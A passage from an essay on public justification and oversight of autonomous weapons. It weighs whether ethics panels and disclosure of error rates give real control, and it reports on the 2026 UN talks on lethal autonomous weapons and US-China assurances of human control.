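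Critics of company ethics boards worry that a panel can make a project look respectable without restraining it. Lushenko's experiment gives this worry some support. The strike killed one civilian in every version of the story, so allied approval had not prevented the death. But when the country used drones tactically, approval made the strike seem more legitimate, and participants blamed the country no more than those who had read nothing about approval or how the country used drones. If the mere appearance of oversight has this effect, a government could gain support from a panel with no power.

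This is a good objection to treating the FCAS panel, which had no published powers, as proof of control. It is weaker against the analysis Koch proposed, which outsiders are supposed to be able to test. A project could answer the objection by publishing how often its checkers had refused something and what the engineers changed as a result. If the checkers had refused nothing in ten years, that would give citizens reason to doubt the checks.

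Openness might also slow defence or help an enemy. Checkers can limit the help to an enemy by publishing only their verdicts, but delay is harder to avoid. In Germany, supporters of armed drones argued mainly that the drones would protect soldiers in Afghanistan, but the last German soldiers left there in June 2021, nine months before the committees approved the missiles. Koch would add that giving up superior technology also means giving up the ability to act responsibly, because better sensors and software can make attacks more precise.

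Most of the German delay came from disagreement within coalitions rather than from engineers writing reports. The parties had promised an examination in 2013 without agreeing on what result would satisfy them, so each could ask for more debate. An analysis with a deadline and stated criteria might have brought a decision sooner, for or against. In an emergency, a government could deploy a weapon for a limited period while the checkers finish, provided the permission expires unless parliament renews it.

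The third worry is that an honest analysis will reveal faults and reduce support for the project. This could happen, since support depends heavily on error rates. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also cites psychological research showing that people forgive human mistakes more readily than mistakes by machines.

But the public may already imagine something worse than the truth. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target, their average estimates were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remotely piloted one. A ministry that admitted to a 10 per cent error rate would be disclosing a serious fault, but its drone would still look much better than these people had assumed. Secrecy leaves such guesses uncorrected. It also makes a later scandal more damaging, because people learn of the fault and the concealment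 together.

The worry also depends on confusing acceptance with acceptability. If a drone often mistakes buses for missile launchers, support for it ought to fall. A ministry that hides the error rate may keep voters' support, but it does so by withholding the fact they would most want to know.

### Promises between states in late 2026

Governments also have to justify their weapons to one another, and they agree more readily on principles than on evidence. According to a United Nations transcript, the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible international instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, had welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred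 to machines. Koch's demand for a "somebody" therefore faces little open opposition.

The agreement on human control is less solid. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The scope could also be contentious. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Read literally, that includes a Patriot battery in automatic mode, so an agreement might have to exempt weapons that people have accepted for decades.

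States then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States instead suggested five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

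The compromise of 21 November gives the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

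The outcome is further evidence against the first premise. A large majority of states wanted to negotiate a treaty, and polls had shown majorities against autonomous weapons for years, but a few military powers could still block one under the consensus rule. Disapproval abroad evidently does not stop a government from building a weapon if its own parliament will fund it.

A binding rule would also need evidence of compliance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Without something like sealed records of each attack, other states would usually have to rely on a government's own account of that involvement.

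The United States and China gave only spoken assurances on this point. After President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

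Two years earlier, both governments had put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would cover far more weapons, but there is no agreed text to hold them to. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a commander switched the system on that morning.
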